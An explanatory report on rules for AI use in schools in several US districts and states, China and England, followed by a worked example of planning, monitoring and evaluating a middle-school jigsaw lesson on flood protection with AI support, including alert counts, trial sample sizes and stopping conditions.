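A New York City middle school could not let students talk to a group agent during a jigsaw lesson. The teacher could still use an approved AI tool to write the cards, but would be responsible for their accuracy. The city also bans using AI to monitor behavior, grade, or make placement or promotion decisions, so a dashboard showing which groups are off task might break its rules. A school would need to ask the district whether tracking who speaks counts as monitoring behavior.

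Los Angeles went further and barred students of all ages from using generative AI on school-issued devices this school year, News From The States reports. Previously, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after instruction in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. A committee was already preparing recommendations on AI for the school board. Its chair, Kelly Gonez, broadly supported the new restrictions but told LAist that they came as a surprise.

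These policies may not be permanent. Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* recounts that both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and had begun to reverse that decision by August 2023. New York expects recommendations in April 2027 for later years. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago are signing a pledge to demand a longer moratorium, of three years.

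These rules may also be hard to enforce. Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that companies are quickly building AI into many digital tools that students already use. A teacher may need to check for AI features even in a program the class has used for years.

### China and England

Guidance that China's education ministry released in May 2025 bars primary school students from using open-ended AI content generation on their own. It also tells teachers not to let AI take over their central role in teaching.

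England gives schools more freedom than New York does and relies more on accountability. The Department for Education's 2025 policy on generative AI lets schools decide how to use it, but both the school and the person who produces a document with AI remain responsible for its content, including any errors. The department also expects close supervision when students use such tools.

### What each rule requires of the adult

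The table covers only what each rule itself requires. Ordinary licensing laws may separately require a certified teacher in a public school.

| Rule | Present in the room | Qualified | Reviews AI output | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI from December 2027 | Not required | Competent and trained, not necessarily a teacher | Must be able to override it | School and supplier |
| California community colleges | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
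| California public schools | Not specified | Only has to be human | Not specified | Not specified |
| Illinois community colleges | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Oklahoma public schools | Must supervise, but the law doesn't define how | Any authorized employee | Yes, before use | School employees |
| New York City high school pilots | Yes | Trained educator | Not specified | Teacher |

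Of the state laws, only those for community colleges clearly require a qualified instructor, even though their students are adults or close to it. The rules for children leave more room for guides.

### Whether these rules protect students or jobs

Supporters of these laws openly want to protect jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* quotes Illinois senator Mike Porfirio as saying the state's law would protect teachers' jobs and "secure a legitimate education for our students". California unions sponsored the 2026 bill to extend the community college rules to the state university. The bill had passed the state Senate 37 to 0 when an Assembly committee considered it in June. It defines faculty the same way as the California Faculty Association's 2022 contract with the university, so it would protect the same jobs the union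 bargains for.

A law can serve teachers' interests and still be good for students. The Illinois law and California's college laws leave faculty free to use AI, which weakens the criticism that the Illinois law will hold back innovation. Illinois representative Paul Jacobs made a more convincing criticism when he called the bill too vague to work. A law that bans AI only as the sole source of instruction may neither block useful software nor guarantee much human teaching.

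Unions can also seek contract clauses against replacing teachers with AI. Such a clause binds only the employer that signs it, but members can enforce it through the contract's grievance procedure. The clause would also have to cover vacancies to protect students' time with teachers as well as current jobs.

Bans on students' use of AI are easier to criticize for keeping help from students. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts the new limits with growing evidence on the effects of students using AI directly. Some of that evidence is favorable, as in Sierra Leone, but students in central China who apparently used chatbots to do their homework learned less. New York's pause is therefore defensible, provided the city uses the year to learn more. It has promised only a limited evaluation of its pilots. If more schools apply than it can accept, choosing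 them by lottery would let it compare similar classes with and without the tools.

Rules that require a qualified teacher can do the most harm where a school can't find one. In El Salvador, children using software with an unqualified supervisor learned about as much mathematics as those taught by certified teachers. A strict qualification rule would forbid that arrangement even when the lesson would otherwise be canceled.

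Defenders of such rules can reply that an exemption for shortages gives a school a reason to leave the post empty, since a supervisor usually costs less than a teacher. The Salvadoran result also concerns mathematics practice, not discussions or experiments. A reasonable compromise would allow supervised software for solo practice while the school advertises the post at a normal salary, and end the exemption after a fixed period. In the meantime, a qualified teacher from another class could lead group activities.

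## Planning and testing a group lesson with AI: a worked example

In most places, the law still lets teachers decide which parts of a group lesson to give to AI. Suppose a teacher has 28 twelve-year-olds in seven groups of four, studying how a town can protect itself from floods. Each student in a group has a card on a different method: walls, wetlands upstream, early warnings or moving houses. The students teach each other their methods and then agree on a plan for an imaginary town. All figures for this class are illustrative.

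The activity lasts 35 minutes, which is too short for a full jigsaw. York University's *Aronson's Jigsaw* (2022), a guide for instructors, allows 75 to 150 minutes, including at least ten for each student's presentation. The teacher therefore has students read their cards and meet in expert groups the day before. During the activity, each student has seven minutes to teach the others, and the group has seven minutes for its plan. A class discussion and a short quiz follow in the next lesson.

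### Dividing the work

| Task | Who handles it | Reason | Sign that the choice is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the four cards | AI drafts, teacher checks | The teacher can read four cards before class | Students with the same card make the same mistake in the quiz |
| Forming the groups | Teacher | The teacher knows who mocks whom | The same student keeps going silent or asks to move |
| Rehearsing an explanation | AI, in a private chat the day before | Classmates don't hear the first attempt | Students read out the AI's sentences but can't answer questions about them |
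| Teaching the other three | Students, with the AI silent | Students need practice at explaining | Students turn to the screen before asking the classmate with the card |
| Noticing who needs help | Both | Software can track silence, and the teacher can interpret it | The teacher ignores alerts, or groups without alerts turn out to be stuck |
| Giving a stuck group a hint | AI if the group asks, then the teacher | One good question may be enough | Groups keep asking, or copy down the replies |
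| Handling conflict and distress | Teacher | It takes authority and knowledge of the students | The teacher hears about it only after the lesson |
| Closing discussion and grades | Teacher | Somebody has to correct mistakes and answer for the grades | Quiz answers contradict what the class seemed to agree on |

A group that gets stuck should look for help among its own members first, then from the AI, then from the teacher. Most of the teachers interviewed for *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026) also wanted students to try helping each other before an adult stepped in. One estimated that students can solve a problem with their teammates 70% of the time. A student who is upset or in danger should go straight to the teacher.

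The teacher also needs something to do at tables where nobody has asked for help. Reading Rockets, an American website on teaching reading, suggests asking groups how they are making sure that everyone understands and gets a say. It also recommends a worksheet on which each group collects what its experts have taught. In the flood lesson, the teacher would see from an empty box under "wetlands" that a group had written nothing on that topic, which a microphone might miss.

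### How many alerts one teacher can answer

With seven groups and 35 minutes, the teacher has five minutes per group. Dividing the activity into seven five-minute intervals gives 49 combinations of group and interval. Suppose a group needs help in 20% of these, and the software detects 80% of those cases but also wrongly flags 15% of the combinations in which the group doesn't need help.

| | Number | Alerts |
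|---|---|---|
| Group needs help | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Group does not need help | 39.2 | 5.9 |
| Total | 49 | 13.7 |

The teacher would get about 14 alerts, about eight of them correct, and the software would miss two cases. If the teacher first spent a minute at every table, 28 minutes would be left, or two minutes per alert. That is just about possible if the alerts arrive one at a time and the teacher spends no time walking between tables. The teacher would also get about six times as many alerts per minute as each staff member who used ClassAid in a programming class.

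The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how often groups need help. If they need it only 5% of the time, the same software sends about nine alerts, of which two are right. A rate that low is realistic, since students in the Colorado recordings were stuck, off task or working separately about 6% of the time.

A tool can score much higher on accuracy than this and still give the teacher too much to watch. *ArguScale* (Keelawat, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that marks moments such as hesitations and interruptions in several discussions at once. It found 98% of the hesitations that researchers had identified in recordings, and about 80% of the hesitations it reported were real. Some of the false reports involved students who paused a lot because they were less fluent in English. Students who really are hesitating also don't necessarily need help.

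The researchers tried the dashboard in two ten-minute online sessions, each with four groups, and it marked 283 moments. At the same rate, the flood lesson would produce nearly 870. ArguScale plots them on a timeline instead of sending an alert for each one, and the instructor chooses which kinds to show. In a laboratory study with 20 instructors and teaching assistants, this helped them find relevant moments faster and more accurately. But when three teaching assistants tried an early version that offered short audio clips, none played any during the discussion. They preferred things they could check quickly, such as whether a group was silent.

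It therefore seems best to give the teacher only a few signals that are easy to check. Another system, *SPHERE* (2024), uses a language model to pick out critical issues in programming classes and shows them in a live feed. In the flood lesson, the software could alert the teacher when a group asks for help or has been silent for three minutes, and show how long ago the teacher visited each table.

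Those signals would miss a lively group that has gone off topic. *Walking through Discussions* describes such a group in a university class whose instructor followed the groups on a phone. The group was talking more than any other, but the phone showed that it had drifted from the topic, the risks of using AI in academic writing, and had not discussed seven of the expected points. The instructor asked whether AI output could be trusted and what using it directly might lead to, and the group then covered four of the seven.

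This system took 15 minutes to set up in the room, and someone had to record voice samples and list the expected points beforehand. A school would have to do all this before the lesson or lose almost half of the activity. For most lessons, a worksheet and a teacher who visits every table are probably a better use of the time.

### Why the teacher cannot approve every message

If the AI sends one message per group per minute, as the Colorado agent did in classrooms, seven groups will receive 245 messages in a 35-minute activity. At ten seconds each, a teacher who did nothing else would need about 41 minutes to approve them, which is longer than the activity. The tutors in the LearnLM trial could approve every message because they handled only a few chats at a time and had no classroom to run.

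Sending fewer messages would reduce the time the teacher spends approving them, but perhaps not enough. At the slower pace of the Colorado experts, the class would receive about 72 messages, which would take the teacher 12 minutes to approve. A limit of two messages per group would cut that to a little over two minutes, but a message might still wait while the teacher was talking to another table.

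The teacher can instead limit the AI to a list of questions checked before class, from which it could choose when a group asks for help. Reading 20 questions would take less than four minutes. They might include "Which method would still work if the power failed?" or "Has everyone said what they think?" The AI would be less able to respond to what a particular group had said, but it could not invent facts about floods. The teacher should also be able to silence it at one table or all of them, as ClassAid's staff could.

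If the AI does write its own messages, the teacher could read a random sample after the lesson. Reading 30 messages would take five minutes, but a sample without errors is weak evidence that the rest are fine. If one message in 50 is wrong, a sample of 30 will contain no errors about 55% of the time. If the teacher samples 30 messages from each of five lessons, the chance of finding no errors falls to about 5%. For a class of this size, preset questions and a weekly sample seem reasonable together.

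### How many classes a trial of learning needs

The school will naturally want to know whether students learn more with the AI. Suppose it wants to detect a gain of 0.2 SD. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists (80% power). If students were independent of each other, the number needed in each arm, with or without AI, would be:

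students per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many students.

But students in a class are not independent. They share a teacher and influence each other, so 28 students from one class provide less information than 28 students from 28 classes. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes rather than among students in the same class. Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, give the standard correction, called the design effect, for groups of n students:

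design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With 28 students per class and ρ = 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 27 × 0.15 = 5.05. Each arm then needs 392 × 5.05, or about 1,980 students in 71 classes, so the whole trial would need 142 classes and nearly 4,000 students.

The value of 0.15 is plausible but far from certain. *Improving the Design of Evaluations that Include Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Mulolli, Hedberg and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the variation in state test scores lies between teachers in the same school, using data from Michigan, North Carolina, Kentucky and Maryland. The estimates ranged from about 0.03 to 0.40, depending on state, grade and subject. The trial would need 26 classes per arm at 0.03 and 166 at 0.40.

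A test before the trial, or pretest, reduces these numbers a great deal. Much of the difference between two classes in June already existed in September, and researchers can subtract the part that earlier scores predict. If the pretest explains a share B of the variation between classes and a share W of the variation within them, the calculation becomes:

classes per arm = 392 × [ρ × (1 − B) + (1 − ρ) × (1 − W) / n]

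In the four states, the previous year's scores explained about 73% to 99% of the variation between teachers and 43% to 68% of the variation among a teacher's students. With cautious values of 80% and 50%, the trial needs about 18 classes per arm instead of 71. A more exact calculation for so few classes gives 19.

Those percentages come from state exams in reading, mathematics and science. An earlier exam would probably predict less about scores on a short quiz on floods, and perhaps very little about how well students cooperate. Hedges and Hedberg also found that pretests explain less of the variation in scores in low-achieving schools, but scores also vary less between those schools, which partly offsets the weaker prediction.

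Under the same assumptions, a school with eight suitable classes, four in each arm, could reliably detect only gains of about 1 SD or more, or about 0.5 SD or more with the pretest. The teacher-led lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone produced a gain of 0.26 SD. A single school would probably miss a gain that small and might wrongly conclude that the AI had no effect. Ten schools with four classes each could run a useful trial together.

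### What one school can measure

One school can still find out whether students use the AI, whether they all take part, what they can do without it and whether it causes harm. One of two parallel classes, chosen by coin toss, could use the AI for the flood lesson while the other works without it, and they could swap for the next topic. Swapping prevents an easy topic or a strong class from always favoring the same arrangement.

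The school should first check whether students use the AI, because it can't help them if they don't. In the reading trials by Robinson and colleagues, children without a tutor used the program in only four or five weeks on average, although the trials lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Averages can mislead, so the flood class should count how many groups asked the AI for help, how often, and whether the same student always did the asking.

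A colleague could measure participation by sitting at two tables for ten minutes each and counting how often each student speaks. Software is still unreliable at counting this.

Students take the quiz alone and without AI. It could have two questions on each of the four cards. The six questions about classmates' cards matter most, because the answers depend on how well students taught each other. If students with AI do better on their own card but worse on the others, the private rehearsal may have helped but the discussion may have gone less well. Another question about a different town would test whether students can apply what they learned.

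The record of harm should cover false statements by the AI, complaints, insults, lost time and any recording of students without permission. The teacher should also ask students privately whether anything went wrong, because a child the others ignore may not complain.

### Measuring cooperation

A good flood plan does not prove that the group worked together. Instructors interviewed for *CPVis* (2025), a study of students who program in groups, said some groups finished quickly because one member did the work. The school therefore needs a separate measure of cooperation, and researchers have validated several.

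The shortest is the LiFEsports Initiative's *Teamwork Scale for Youth* (2016), from Ohio State University. Students rate eight statements, such as "I make an effort to include other members of my group", from 1 to 5, and the score is the average. The developers tested it with 460 young people and checked whether it measured the same thing at different times, so it is a sensible choice for comparing the start and end of a term.

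*Youth Teamwork Skills Survey* (Grack Nelson, 2018) is a more detailed questionnaire for grades 6 to 12. Its 28 questions take five to ten minutes and cover sharing ideas, checking understanding and listening. A school can use the four listening questions alone. Answers to questions about the same skill agree fairly well (0.70 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect). But Grack Nelson developed the survey for science and technology programs outside school hours and had not tested it as a before-and-after measure.

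Both questionnaires record what students think of themselves, so an observer should also watch what they do. *Towards a generalized competency model of collaborative problem solving*, by Sun, Shute and colleagues, lists behaviors to look for. The researchers tested the list with middle school students working face to face and college students working online. Helpful behaviors include building on someone's idea, asking others for suggestions and encouraging them. Harmful ones include ignoring a question and making fun of someone.

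*The Relationship between Collaborative Problem-Solving Skills and Group-to-Individual Learning Transfer* (Sun, Shute and colleagues, 2025) is a later study of 249 university students in groups of three. It tested which behaviors predicted how much physics each student learned. Only the set called "maintaining team function," which includes staying on task and encouraging others, predicted learning. This is a good reason to include those behaviors in a school's checklist, although the study doesn't prove that encouragement causes learning, and the students were adults on video calls.

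The researchers' coders were trained and could replay recordings, but a colleague at a table could track perhaps five behaviors. Two colleagues should first watch the same group and compare their counts, because if they disagree, an apparent difference between lessons may come only from who was observing. For the flood class, the eight-statement scale at the start and end of term, plus these observations, would be enough.

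### When to stop

The school should write its stopping conditions before the first lesson, when nobody yet has a result to defend. It should also name someone who can end the trial, preferably not the person who chose the product. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI gives dangerous advice or insults a student | Stop at once |
| The AI records a student without permission | Stop at once |
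| The teacher cannot silence the AI | Stop at once |
| Scores on classmates' cards are lower with AI in three of four comparisons | Pause and investigate |
| The teacher spends more than five of the 35 minutes at a screen | Reduce alerts or messages |
| A group gets no visit from the teacher | Change the teacher's route, then pause if it happens again |
| Fewer than half of the alerts are right over three lessons | Turn alerts off |
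| Fewer than a third of groups use the AI over four lessons | End the trial |

Chance alone can trigger some of these conditions. Even if the AI makes no difference to quiz scores, they will be lower with it in at least three of four comparisons about 31% of the time, so that result doesn't prove harm. But a school can pause the tool without proof of harm if it hasn't yet seen a benefit.

The school should also limit how long students may use the AI, since software ran over its planned time in Houston's pilot and cut into other activities. In the flood lesson, the private rehearsal could end after ten minutes, even if some students don't feel ready. Printed cards and a list of the preset questions would let the groups carry on if the teacher had to switch the AI off.
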